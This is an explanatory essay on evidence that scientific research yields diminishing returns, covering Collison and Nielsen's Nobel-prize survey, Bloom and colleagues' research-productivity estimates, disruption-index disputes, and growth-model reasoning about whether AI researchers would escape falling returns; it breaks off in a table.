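# Collison and Nielsen on diminishing returns to science, and whether AI research escapes them

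## What did Collison and Nielsen ask scientists, and what did the answers show?

Science has grown enormously over the past century in people, money and published papers. Economists and people who study science have long asked whether discovery has kept up. AI gives the question practical importance, because if each new result takes more effort than the last, a large number of AI systems doing research may bring less progress than their number suggests.

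In November 2018, Patrick Collison, who co-founded the payments company Stripe, and Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about how science works, published the essay *Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck* in The Atlantic. ArtsJournal's *We’re Spending More On Scientific Research* gives their main conclusion that, in scientists' judgement, the most important breakthroughs have arrived at "a near-constant rate", while the time and money going into research have increased vastly. Science therefore looks far less efficient per dollar and per person than it was.

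The conclusion depends on distinguishing the rate of progress from research productivity. The rate of progress is how much science advances in a year. Research productivity is progress per unit of research effort, measured in researchers, hours or dollars. Suppose 100 researchers make ten advances a year, and decades later 400 researchers make ten equally important advances a year. The rate of progress is the same, but research productivity has fallen by three quarters. Diminishing returns to research means that each additional unit of effort yields less progress than the one before.

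Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018), a blog post from the same month, draws on work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues to describe this pattern of constant progress alongside exponential growth in the number of researchers in most fields that anyone can measure. Collison and Nielsen accept that progress continues, but object that it takes increasing effort. The blogger behind The Wolf Report's *Is science stagnant, a rant* replies that phones and computers keep getting better, which doesn't address that objection.

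### The survey

Importance is hard to measure, so Collison and Nielsen asked scientists to judge it. They showed physicists pairs of discoveries that had won the Nobel Prize in Physics and asked which had contributed more to scientific understanding. The essay's sample question, which the blog Nanopolitan quotes, pairs the discovery of the neutron with that of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. Collison and Nielsen compared the exercise to a round-robin tournament with expert judges.

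Ninety-three physicists from the world's top-ranked departments judged a total of 1,370 pairs of physics discoveries. According to the Wolf Report, a detailed but hostile source, Collison and Nielsen approached about 1,000 physicists at 54 universities and gave each respondent 20 pairs. Respondents skipped a pair if they did not know one of the discoveries. Collison and Nielsen ran the same survey for chemistry and for physiology or medicine.

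Each discovery counted toward the decade in which scientists made it, even if the prize came much later. Chase, Gibbs and Wevers, whose list of physics prizes gives approximate dates for much of the work, date Pyotr Kapitsa's liquefaction of helium to 1932. His prize came in 1978, but the work would count toward the 1930s.

Collison and Nielsen turned the answers into a win probability for each decade. The economist Matt Clancy, in *Science is getting harder*, describes it as the chance that respondents would pick a random discovery from that decade over a random discovery from another. If scientists thought all decades equally good, every decade would score 50 per cent. The scores must average 50 per cent when every pair of decades carries equal weight, so one decade's score can rise only if others fall. The scores also don't reflect how much more important scientists thought the winning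 discovery was, so a discovery that a physicist considers ten times as important as its rival counts as one win, the same as a discovery considered only slightly more important.

The measure is also imprecise. If the 1,370 pairs were spread evenly over nine decades, each decade would have about 300 comparisons. The standard error would then be roughly three percentage points even if every judgement were independent, so a difference of a few points between neighbouring decades is weak evidence of a real change.

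The graph covers discoveries from 1901 to 1990. In a passage that the economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced in *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018), Collison and Nielsen explain that "just three discoveries made since 1990" had won a Nobel by then, too few for a good estimate. They treated the shortage itself as evidence of decline, because the Nobel committee had preferred to go back to work from the 1970s and 1980s, which physicists did not rate highly.

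### What the scientists answered

Physicists rated the 1910s through the 1930s highest, when quantum mechanics took shape. The essay quotes Paul Dirac, a founder of quantum mechanics, on a time when "even second-rate physicists could make first-rate discoveries". UnHerd, a British opinion site that covered the essay, notes a second high point in the 1960s, when the cosmic microwave background was discovered and the quark model was proposed, after which the ratings fall.

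In chemistry and medicine, by contrast, Clancy reports that scientists rated discoveries from the second half of the twentieth century above those from the first, with no obvious trend within the second half.

The survey shows a decline in one of three fields. On its face, that is weak support for an essay about science in general, and the argument depends on what we should have expected in the other two.

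### Why a flat line can mean falling returns

Clancy notes that the number of scientists and papers rose substantially between 1950 and 1980. More scientists should produce more candidates for a prize, and the best of a large group should be better than the best of a small one. If later winners are only as good as earlier ones, something has offset the extra numbers.

Suppose every researcher makes one draw from the same unchanging pool of possible discoveries, and a later decade has four times as many researchers as an earlier one. The best draw overall is equally likely to be any researcher's, and four-fifths of the researchers belong to the later decade, so the later decade's best discovery should beat the earlier decade's best 80 per cent of the time. With k times as many researchers, the probability is k/(k + 1).

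Collison and Nielsen compared winners chosen at random, not only the best discovery of each decade. With many prizes per decade, the expected figure is even higher. It climbs towards 1 − 1/(2k), or 87.5 per cent when k is four, because the later decade's fourth-best discovery is then about as good as the earlier decade's best. Respondents' mistakes pull every score towards 50 per cent, but the line should still rise steeply. The line for chemists and life scientists was flat.

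If the number of researchers quadruples and the quality of the winning discoveries stays the same, each researcher's chance of making a discovery above any given high bar has fallen to a quarter of what it was. Research productivity has therefore fallen, even though the graph shows no decline in quality.

The weak point is the assumption that additional researchers are as good as existing ones. If universities expanded by hiring less able people, or people who duplicated each other's work, output per head would fall even if good ideas were no harder to find. The survey supports the claim that returns have diminished, but it cannot show whether the cause is scarcer ideas, less able researchers or duplicated work.

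### The rest of the essay's case

Collison and Nielsen measured effort, the other half of the ratio, with ordinary statistics. As UnHerd summarises them, American universities have awarded far more doctorates in science and engineering since the 1960s, and public funding and the number of scientific publications have also grown greatly. The average research team nearly quadrupled in size over the twentieth century. Ernest Rutherford was the only author of the 1911 paper that announced the discovery of the atomic nucleus, while the two papers that announced the Higgs particle in 2012 had about a thousand authors each.

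Collison and Nielsen suspected that science had "remained too focused on established fields", where progress gets harder, and hoped that a faster supply of new fields would open new questions. They did not conclude that science is running out of things to find. In the closing passage, which Lifeboat Foundation's *Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck* reproduces, they called for "a large-scale institutional response" from grant agencies, universities and policymakers. They suggested that none had come because most scientists want more research funding, and admitting diminishing returns might look like a betrayal of their collective interest. Nielsen kept working on the subject, writing a long essay in 2022 on how to improve the social processes of science and reflections on diminishing returns in January 2023.

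### How far to trust the ratings

If the figures on the blog The Wolf Report are right, about nine in ten of the physicists Collison and Nielsen approached did not reply. This would distort the result only if those who replied prefer different eras from those who didn't, which nobody has shown. The blogger also complains that hardly any pair can have had two judges, so raters could not be checked against each other. This is partly a mistake, because the blogger's count of 5,600 possible pairs includes each pair twice. With 2,800 pairs, random assignment would have given a couple of hundred of them more than one judge. Each decade's score also pools some 300 judgements, so individual disagreements should largely cancel.

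Averaging the responses would not correct for gaps in knowledge that respondents share. A specialist in lasers may know little about cosmic rays, and respondents skipped about a quarter of their pairs, some 490 of 1,860. Each skipped pair removes an obscure discovery from its decade's average. The early prizes include some very minor work, such as Nils Gustaf Dalén's automatic gas flow regulators, which won in 1912. If today's physicists have forgotten more of the minor winners from around 1910 than from around 1980, the skipping makes the early decades look better than they should.

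Fame probably also makes the older discoveries seem more important. Every physics student learns quantum mechanics, and the consequences of older work have had longer to appear. Importance can take a very long time to recognise, as Nielsen has since discussed with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Michael Nielsen*. Patel gives the example of Darwin, who in 1859 published an idea whose essence farmers must have observed since antiquity.

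The best answer to the charge of nostalgia is that chemists and life scientists preferred discoveries from the later half of the century, though they had the same reasons to favour old and famous work. Even the most recent discoveries in the survey were almost 30 years old, so scientists in every field had the benefit of hindsight. A remaining concern applies only to physics, where later work, however good, rests on foundations laid in the 1920s. A question about contributions to understanding will always favour those foundations. One could call that a bias in the question, but it is also close to what people mean when they say that the big discoveries come first.

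The survey is also limited by its reliance on Nobel Prizes, which cover only part of science. Lab Manager's *Nobel Prize-Winning Work Is Concentrated in Minority of Scientific Fields* (2020) reports an analysis by John Ioannidis and colleagues in which five of 114 fields accounted for more than half of the science prizes from 1995 to 2017. Gaule (2026), in *The “Missing Nobels”*, ranked the 99 most prestigious scientific prizes and found that they heavily reward physics relative to its size and neglect computer science and engineering. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences stretched its categories in 2024, when it gave the physics prize for work on artificial neural networks and part of the chemistry prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins. The 2018 survey included neither, because the neural-network research, which dates largely from the 1980s, had not yet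 won a prize, and AlphaFold came long after the 1990 cut-off.

This objection seriously weakens any claim about science as a whole. It is less of a problem for the essay's own diagnosis, that established fields have slowed and progress might speed up in new ones, because a survey of Nobel Prizes covers established fields.

### The queue for the prize

The gap between discovery and prize has widened for decades. In *The Nobel Prize delay*, Della Briotta Parolo, Pan and colleagues (2014) fitted an exponential curve to the gap and found that it grew by about 1.2 per cent a year in physics and 0.8 per cent in chemistry and medicine. At that rate, the physics delay doubles in just under 60 years. Before 1940, 61 per cent of physics prizes came within ten years of the discovery. After 1985, only 15 per cent did, and 60 per cent came after more than 20 years. *Measuring the Potential of Scientific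 Literature* (2025) puts the average delay over the whole history of the prizes at 16 to 18 years. Scientific American's *Nobel Prizes Are Taking Longer to Award Groundbreaking Research* reports that the average in the decade before 2023 was 30 years in chemistry and 26 in medicine.

Collison and Nielsen read the lack of recent winners as a bad sign, but it could mean that great discoveries have become more common. A yearly prize can honour at most two discoveries in a field, so if there were more great discoveries, a queue would form and the committee would spend its time on old work.

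Della Briotta Parolo and colleagues considered this explanation and tended to reject it. The committee still moves fast when it wants to, as it did for graphene and for the accelerating expansion of the universe. Clancy makes the same point with CRISPR gene editing, which won in 2020, eight years after its development. He also argues that if the queue were full of excellent work, the 1980s discoveries that had already won should look outstanding, but the scientists surveyed did not rate them that way. This argument is good but incomplete, because the committee was still awarding prizes for 1980s work after 2018. The 2025 physics prize, for example, went to work from that decade on quantum tunnelling in electrical circuits.

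The count can now include eight more years of prizes. Chase and colleagues list the physics prizes up to 2021, and 梅, 冯 and 李 (2026) list those from 2016 to 2026 in *刚刚，2026年诺贝尔物理奖揭晓！*, a report on the Chinese site ScienceNet. Nine of the discoveries clearly date from after 1990, going by when researchers obtained the result.

| Prize | Discovery | Date of the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2001 | Bose–Einstein condensation in a gas of atoms | 1995 |
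| 2010 | Graphene experiments | 2004 |
| 2011 | Accelerating expansion of the universe | 1998 |
| 2015 | Neutrino oscillations | 1998–2001 |
| 2017 | Gravitational waves | 2015 |
| 2019 (half) | Planet orbiting a Sun-like star | 1995 |
| 2020 (half) | Massive compact object at the centre of the galaxy | 1990s–2000s |
| 2023 | Attosecond pulses of light | 2001 |
| 2026 | High-energy neutrinos from deep space | 2013 |

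Five of the nine had already won when the essay appeared, so its figure of three looks too low. Collison and Nielsen may have dated some of the work from its origins. That choice matters for the latest prize. Fattaruso (2026), in *Francis Halzen to receive 2026 Nobel Prize in Physics*, traces the idea of catching neutrinos in natural water or ice to the early 1960s, Halzen's sketch of a detector at the South Pole to 1988 and the first detections to 2013. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2026* (2026), honours both the observatory and the discovery, so either 1988 or 2013 is defensible. A generous count would also include the prizes of 2005, 2006, 2012, 2014 and 2022, which rest partly on work from the 1990s.

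Chase and colleagues date at least thirteen pieces of prize-winning work to the 1920s. The last of these won in 1954, 25 to 34 years after the years of that decade, and work from the 1990s has now had slightly longer to win. The 1990s have four clear winners, or about ten counting every doubtful case. That is still fewer than the 1920s, even though there were far more physicists, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how the work is dated. The shortage of recent winners is therefore weaker evidence of decline than it seemed in 2018.

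## What other evidence is there that research yields less for the same effort?

Economists have tried to measure what research produces more directly than by looking at prizes. They compare the growth of a quantity that research is supposed to improve, such as the number of transistors on a chip, with the effort that went into improving it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, did this for chips, crops, medicines, companies and the American economy as a whole. They concluded that research effort is rising substantially while research productivity is falling sharply.

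Their starting point is a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × effective researchers

The growth rate is the yearly percentage improvement in whatever is being studied. The number of effective researchers is research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers, so that pay rises alone don't count as extra effort. For example, a laboratory that spends $10 million when skilled workers earn $100,000 has 100 effective researchers, and it still has 100 if its budget and the wage both double.

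Bloom and colleagues infer research productivity by dividing the growth rate by the number of effective researchers, so anything that slows growth or inflates spending will lower their estimate, whether or not good ideas have become scarcer.

### Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows roughly 35 per cent a year. The rate held steady for nearly half a century, but the research effort behind it grew. In the 2017 working-paper version of their study, Bloom, Jones and colleagues added up the research spending of Intel, Texas Instruments, Motorola and more than two dozen other firms, and found that the same doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

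With growth constant and effort up 18-fold, research productivity must have fallen to an eighteenth of its old level. It fell by about 6.8 per cent a year over the 43 years from 1971 to 2014, or by half every ten years. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in that period, so each doubling took about 14 per cent more researchers than the one before.

All the change in this calculation comes from the number of researchers, so the result depends on how they are counted. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2018) list several alternatives in slides for a talk. Narrower and broader definitions of chip research give falls of between 8-fold and 26-fold. If progress is measured by the industry's total factor productivity (output not explained by the amounts of labour and capital used) instead of transistor counts, the mildest version gives a fivefold fall, or 3.2 per cent a year. Every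 version gives a decline, though its size is uncertain.

### Crops, medicines, firms and the economy

Bloom and colleagues compared the growth of American crop yields per acre with public and private research on each crop. Yields have roughly doubled since 1960. Research effort on better corn and soybean seed rose about 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, while yield growth stayed level or slowed. Bui (2025), in teaching slides on the published article, argues that a move to poorer land is unlikely to be hiding researchers' progress, because the acreage of some crops has shrunk and land quality would have to fall implausibly fast to explain the result.

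In medicine, research effort by drug companies rose nearly 15-fold between 1970 and 2015, while yearly American approvals of drugs with a new active ingredient rose only about threefold. Counting approvals gives a blockbuster the same weight as a marginal drug. For cancer and heart disease, Bloom and colleagues instead estimated the years of life saved by lower death rates, and measured effort by the number of scientific publications or clinical trials. Years of life saved per cancer publication fell by only 0.6 per cent a year, while years saved per cancer trial fell by 5.1 per cent a year. Cancer research was becoming more productive until the mid-1980s.

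The evidence from companies is broader but less reliable. Among 469 listed American firms with data for three decades, sales growth per effective researcher fell by an average of 11.1 per cent a year. But sales growth is a poor measure of ideas, because successful young firms grow more slowly as they mature, however productive their research is. Bloom and colleagues accept that these data are worse than those in the case studies, but include them because the case studies may not be typical.

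For the economy as a whole, they measured progress by growth in total factor productivity, and effort by national spending on "intellectual property products", which are mostly research and development but also include software, music, books and films. By this measure, effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen 41-fold, or about 5 per cent a year. Most of that fall comes from the extra effort, with slower growth accounting for less than a factor of two.

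### How fast research gets harder

A fall in research productivity can be steep for two quite different reasons: each step forward makes the next one much harder, or people take a great many steps. To separate them, Bloom and colleagues use an equation from earlier growth models:

growth rate of A = α × S × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, S is the number of effective researchers and α is a constant. The exponent β measures how fast research gets harder. When A rises by 1 per cent, research productivity falls by about β per cent, so β is roughly the yearly fall in research productivity divided by the yearly growth of A. For Moore's law that is 6.8 ÷ 35, or about 0.2.

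| Case | Measure of progress | Change in research productivity per year | β |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moore's law, 1971–2014 | Transistors per chip | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn, 1969–2009 | Yield per acre | −9.9% (−6.2%) | 7.2 (4.5) |
| Soybeans, 1969–2009 | Yield per acre | −7.3% (−4.4%) | 6.3 (3.8) |
| Wheat, 1969–2009 | Yield per acre | −6.1% (−3.3%) | 6.8 (3.7) |
| Cotton, 1969–2009 | Yield per acre | −3.4% (+1.3%) | 2.5 (−0.9) |
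| New drugs, 1970–2015 | Approvals | −3.5% | – |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | Years of life saved per clinical trial | −7.2% | – |
| Listed firms, three decades | Sales | −11.1% | 1.1 |
| US economy, 1930–2015 | Total factor productivity | about −5% | 3.1 |

The figures in brackets for crops include research on pesticides and herbicides as well as on seed. With that research included, cotton is an exception, because its research became more productive. Medicine has no β because its progress is not measured as a percentage growth rate.

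The working paper put β for the whole economy at 3.4. The later estimate, as reported in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), is 3.1. It implies that each time the level of technology doubles, keeping growth at the same rate takes 2^3.1, or about 8.6, times as many researchers. Chips needed only 14 per cent more researchers per doubling. Research productivity in semiconductors still fell quickly because the industry kept expanding its research to achieve so many doublings.

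However, the contrast depends partly on how progress is measured. If a chip's usefulness grew only with the cube root of its transistor count, progress measured by usefulness would be a third as fast, and β would be 0.6 instead of 0.2, even with the same engineers making the same chips. So the difference in β between chip research and research in general doesn't show that chip research is fifteen times easier to sustain.

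The estimates also assume that twice as many researchers working at the same time get twice as much done. If they duplicate or obstruct each other's work, S should have an exponent λ (lambda) below 1. With λ at ¾, a value that Bloom and colleagues try, β for the economy drops from 3.1 to 2.4. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, warns that Bloom and colleagues' shortcut for calculating β is prone to error in general, but finds that it gives good results in the cases where they use it.

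### Is this what anyone should have expected?

Slate Star Codex author Scott Alexander heard Bloom's co-author Michael Webb defend their work at the 2018 conference that Collison and Nielsen organised. Many people there asked Webb whether it was fair to compare the percentage growth in transistor density with the absolute number of researchers. Transistors per chip and researchers both rose exponentially, so comparing like with like would show nothing wrong.

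Webb replied that a discovery naturally produces a percentage improvement. A new material that makes transistors 5 per cent smaller along one dimension lets a manufacturer fit 5 per cent more of them on a chip, whether the chip held a hundred before or a million. If discoveries work like that, a constant number of discoveries a year gives constant percentage growth, so we should compare percentage growth with the number of people making discoveries.

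That is a reasonable account of chips, but using exponential growth as the benchmark is still a choice. The commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* also asked why it should be the benchmark, and Bloom and colleagues say a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

In the equation above, absolute improvement per researcher is proportional to A^(1−β), so it rises over time if β is below 1 and falls if β is above 1. For chips, the choice between absolute and proportional improvement determines whether research productivity rose or fell. Transistor density rose about three-million-fold while effort rose 18-fold, so each researcher now adds far more transistors than in 1971. For corn and the economy, the choice hardly matters. Corn yields less than doubled after 1969, while research productivity on corn seed fell 52-fold, so even the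 bushels added per researcher fell more than twentyfold. Moore's law is the most famous example of falling research productivity, but it is also the one most exposed to this objection.

Alexander mainly argued that constant growth from exponentially rising inputs "ought to be our null hypothesis", because it would be absurd to expect growth to rise in step with the inputs. The American economy grew by about 2 per cent a year in 1930. If growth had kept pace with a 25-fold rise in researchers, it would now be 50 per cent a year. He saw the same pattern in sport, where far more people run marathons than in 1900 but records have not fallen any faster.

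Alexander accepts that returns diminish and disputes only that this is surprising. It would have surprised many economists, though. Ritter (2026), in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?*, notes that Paul Romer won a Nobel Prize in 2018 for a model that predicts growth proportional to the number of researchers, which postwar American data contradict. Alexander's argument is stronger against the idea that the trend can be fixed. When the conference moderator asked whether a concerted effort could fix it, almost everyone raised a hand, and Alexander thought they were badly wrong.

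### Does the method miss new kinds of progress?

In April 2026, Nielsen objected that the case studies are narrow because each follows one technology by one measure. He gave the example of GPUs, chips that carry out many calculations at the same time. Their value comes largely from how designers arrange the transistors, which a count of transistors per chip doesn't measure. If progress mostly means opening new lines of work, a study of old ones will find decline even when research as a whole is thriving.

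The choice of cases adds to this worry. Bloom and colleagues also considered solar panels, genome sequencing and the price of light, but left them out because they could not measure the research effort. That is a sound reason, but selecting cases this way favours established fields with long records.

Bloom and colleagues had anticipated the objection in their working paper, which is why they examined the whole economy. In the extreme case, nobody can improve an existing product and all growth comes from inventing new ones, such as steam power, then electricity, then semiconductors. If research productivity in inventing new products were constant, a constant number of researchers could keep the economy growing at a steady rate. In fact, growth held steady or slowed while research effort rose 23-fold. The growth figures include GPUs to the extent that they raise measured output.

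All the growth in research might have gone into refining existing products, while a constant number of people kept inventing new ones as successfully as before. Bloom and colleagues call this possible but unlikely, because it would mean that research effort failed to grow in the one area where its productivity hadn't fallen.

Economic statistics may undercount the benefits of new products, but a constant undercount would not change the trend. Bui points out that measured effort doubles every 10 to 15 years, so for undercounting to explain the apparent fall in research productivity, true growth rates would also have to double every 10 to 15 years without anyone noticing. That would lead to absurd growth rates, like Alexander's figure of 50 per cent.

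The economy-wide figure therefore resolves most of Nielsen's objection. He agrees that some diminishing returns seem to remain, but doubts that they are built into nature. Science was slow and irregular until about 1700 and sped up once people had better ideas and institutions. Another change of that kind could raise returns again, and eighty years of American data cannot rule that out.

### Disruptive papers

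Citations provide a separate line of evidence. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk published a study in Nature of how far papers and patents displace earlier work. They used the CD index, which runs from −1 ("consolidating") to +1 ("disruptive"). A paper scores near +1 if later papers cite it without citing the older work it drew on, and near −1 if they cite both.

The study covered 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents from 1945 to 2010. Huxiu's *科学"大减速* (2026) reports that the average score fell by 79 to 100 per cent, depending on the field. The number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly constant for decades, which resembles the steady rate of breakthroughs Collison and Nielsen described.

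The decline may not be real. *Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026) describes a critique by Vincent Holst and colleagues that Nature published in August 2026, three years after the original paper. Holst and colleagues attribute most of the decline to data anomalies and to how papers with no recorded references were handled. Such a paper scores +1 as soon as anyone cites it, because it has no references for later authors to cite alongside it. If old records lack references more often than new ones, the average score will fall over time even if science has not changed.

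Park and colleagues have replied by criticizing Holst's data and methods, and Holst's group has answered. The two sides use different databases because Park and colleagues relied partly on a commercial one they were not allowed to share. Until someone settles the dispute using a common set of data, the CD index adds little to the case for diminishing returns. The economic evidence does not depend on the index.

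### Why returns might be falling

By November 2026 the debate had largely shifted from whether research productivity had fallen to why. Ritter puts growth in American output per person at about 2.5 per cent a year from 1948 to 1973, 2 per cent from 1974 to 1999 and 1.4 per cent since 2000, while the number of researchers has more than doubled since the early 1970s. He stresses that research remains an excellent investment. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a dollar of federal non-defence research adds $2 to $5 to output over three decades. Smith (2026), in *A golden age of science is coming*, treats the slowdown as a worry from a few years ago, before AI changed the outlook.

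Ritter also observes that Bloom and colleagues, despite their title, mainly show that science has become less efficient, not that ideas are harder to find. Several causes could explain this loss of efficiency, and they have different implications for AI.

The simplest explanation for the declining yield is that people find the easy ideas first. Alexander contrasts phosphorus, which one man discovered in urine in the seventeenth century, with element 117, which took an international collaboration, a rare isotope and several large machines to detect for a few milliseconds.

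Researchers may also need longer training and larger teams as the stock of knowledge grows, a hypothesis known as the burden of knowledge. The economist Benjamin Jones found in 2009 that, over time, inventors were older when they first patented and worked in bigger teams. But Ritter notes that the research workforce has grown greatly even after discounting for longer training.

Research may also have expanded by taking in less able people. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu use American data for 1960 to 2021 to estimate that expansion lowered average researcher ability by 37 to 53 per cent. They estimate that correcting for this shrinks the decline in research productivity by the same proportion. Bloom and colleagues found an eightfold fall between the 1960s and the 2000s, which the correction would reduce to about four- or fivefold.

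The last proposed explanation is that institutions have become worse. According to Ritter, the White House science office appears to hold this view. Huxiu reports that the median age at which American researchers win their first major grant has risen from 35 in the 1980s to 42. But Alexander doubts that bad institutions are the main cause, because they would have had to get steadily worse in every field and every country.

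## Would AI researchers face the same falling returns?

People on opposite sides of the argument over AI cite the same figures from Bloom and colleagues. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a survey of the debate, describes how sceptics can use them. Research productivity has been halving about every 13 years, so people may already have found the easy innovations, and AI-driven technological growth may soon slow. Slow innovation in one industry can also hold back others that depend on its inventions, and such bottlenecks keep getting more expensive to clear.

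Optimists focus on research effort instead. At the 2018 conference, someone told Scott Alexander that science must stagnate soon because the number of human researchers cannot grow exponentially forever. In his Slate Star Codex post, he answered that people who declare an exponential trend impossible have a bad record. He also cited a survey in which AI researchers expected AI to start doing science in about thirty years, which would end the shortage of researchers, though thirty years now looks far too long.

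*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that global research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total cognitive work done by AI grows more than 500 times faster than the human total. Once the two totals are similar in size, combined effort will grow far faster than it ever has.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, applies this to Moore's law. The chip industry took more than four decades to increase its research effort 18-fold. If AI researchers were as capable as human ones, a company could run 18 times as many within hours by taking computers off other work. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as extra machines, grows about tenfold a year, so the company could instead wait a little over a year and run 18 times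 as many at no extra cost.

Optimists such as Genewein and colleagues think AI research probably gets harder, like any other research, but they expect extra effort to outweigh the difficulty.

### Which causes of the decline would AI remove?

AI would remove the problem of less able recruits, since every copy of a model is equally able. But if Ekerdt and Wu's correction for falling ability applied equally to the whole period since 1930, β for the American economy would drop only from 3.1 to between 2.1 and 2.4, so research would still get harder quickly.

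But copies share the same knowledge and habits, so they may try the same things, which would lower λ. Human organisations gain from specialisation as well as from numbers. Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question how much a group of identical models can gain from specialisation.

Large numbers may not make up for limited ability either. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that the standard growth model treats researchers as interchangeable. The model therefore implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same doubt applies to a million copies of a mediocre AI.

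AI would greatly lighten the burden of knowledge. *Scientific stagnation*, a collection of notes on the writer Gwern's website, quotes Benjamin Jones's estimate that great minds typically began active research at 23 at the start of the twentieth century and at 31 by its end. They didn't make up for the later start by being more productive in old age. Jones also found that people whose training was interrupted by the world wars seemed to make up the lost training afterwards, which suggests that they needed it. An AI model needs training too, but every copy starts with what the original learned, and a single model can draw on more fields than any one person.

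AI would not change the fact that researchers find the easy ideas first, and each discovery can only be made once. Tadepalli gives two examples from AI research: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data used to train it. Human researchers have already made those gains, so they are no longer available to an AI successor.

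AI might still find good ideas that people have overlooked. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, treat it as a tool for searching vast numbers of possible combinations, not as a replacement for scientists. They expect it to help more in biology, which has plenty of data to search, than in physics, which has few anomalies to work from, and more with designing things than with thinking of new questions.

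Genewein and colleagues discuss a more pessimistic possibility they call the abstraction barrier. Current models learn from concepts people have already formed. A model trained only on what scientists knew before Newton would probably never arrive at general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. If the barrier is real, AI could work through established fields very quickly and then run out of ideas there, without opening the new fields that Collison and Nielsen hoped for.

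### Minds and institutions

Nielsen doubts that diminishing returns are built into nature. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2026 that the individual minds doing research have hardly changed. The burst of progress after 1700 came once societies had worked out how to train researchers, pay for their work and protect them from the Inquisition. If minds and institutions then stay the same for a long time, returns may diminish even though plenty remains to be found. Nielsen thinks AI could be the next big change in how people do science.

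Nielsen also expects the supply of deep ideas to last, though he calls this speculation and instinct. The 1930s theory of universal computers turned out to contain the ideas behind public-key cryptography and, later, cryptocurrency.

*Scientific stagnation* makes a similar argument about minds. A genius today is clever in much the same way as one 1,500 years ago, so we may learn little about a different kind of mind from the record of human research. AI might begin its own S-curve, progressing rapidly and leveling off only far beyond what humans could reach.

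Nobody can test this on past data, because human minds stayed much the same throughout. But a better mind would not necessarily escape falling returns for good. If an AI researcher did the work of ten people and never improved, the effect would be the same as hiring ten times as many people. Research would speed up for a while and then run into harder problems. To escape falling returns for good, AI would have to reduce the rate at which research gets harder, or keep improving itself.

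Nielsen's account of discovery also gives a reason to doubt that AI research would escape falling returns. He argues that science gets stuck where established methods fail, and that it then helps to have many people trying different ideas. Many identical AI researchers are poorly suited to that.

AI could also do more of the research while institutions stay as they are. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) presents a theoretical model of companies that choose between combining closely related ideas and combining distant ones, which is riskier but more valuable. In the model, a little automation encourages companies to try distant combinations. Under some conditions, a lot of automation discourages them, because rivals also innovate faster and a breakthrough earns monopoly profits for a shorter time. AI could then strengthen the focus on established fields that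 Collison and Nielsen blamed in 2018.

### What the growth equation implies

With λ included, the equation behind the β estimates is:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is again the level of technology, S is research effort and α is a constant. The outcome depends on how S grows.

**Human researchers.** If research effort grows at a steady rate n, S^λ grows at λn, while A^(−β) shrinks at β times the growth rate of A. The two cancel out, and growth is steady, when A grows at λn/β. American research effort has grown by roughly 4 per cent a year since the 1930s. With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, that supports long-run growth in total factor productivity of about 1.3 per cent a year. If the number of researchers stopped rising, productivity growth would halve within about 25 years and keep falling.

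If λ is 1 and AI permanently makes research effort ten times larger, growth is at first ten times faster. Researchers then reach harder problems sooner, and growth gradually returns to its old rate. The level of technology ends up 10^(λ/β) times higher than it would have been, which is about 2.1 times for the economy (β = 3.1) and 100,000 times for chips (β = 0.2).

The second figure is so large partly because it counts transistors. With β at 0.6, the value for the cube-root measure of usefulness, the gain would be about 46-fold. The two cases also look more alike when measured in time. A tenfold rise in effort eventually puts progress ahead by the time effort would otherwise have taken to grow tenfold, which is 58 years for the economy and 34 years for chips. Much of the acceleration would fade early, with economic growth falling from ten times its old rate to twice that rate in about 15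 years.

However, the optimists expect research effort to keep rising. If it grew tenfold every year, technology would improve 2.1-fold every year even with β at 3.1, as long as AI could do all the research and nothing else held progress back. Very fast progress is therefore possible even with a high β, but only if computing power keeps growing exponentially.

Genewein and colleagues get their tenfold figure by multiplying three yearly trends: computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold, spending on hardware 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. The product is 11.25, which they round down. The first two trends depend on factories, electricity and money. Only the gain in algorithms could come from AI research on its own, and that research faces diminishing returns too.

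Better algorithms let the same computers run more AI researchers, who can look for still better algorithms. If research effort S grows in proportion to the level of technology A, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth then accelerates if λ is greater than β, stays steady if they are equal, and slows if λ is smaller, though more gradually than it would without the feedback.

λ and β are difficult to measure separately, but this test needs only their ratio. When technology and effort both grow steadily, λ/β is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. Tadepalli gathers estimates for several kinds of AI software, where progress means needing less computing power for the same performance. The figures for the economy, corn and chips follow from Bloom and colleagues' values of β, with λ = 1.

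| What the research improves | Doublings per doubling of effort | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corn yields (seed research) | 0.14 | – |
| Total factor productivity, US economy | 0.32 | – |
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
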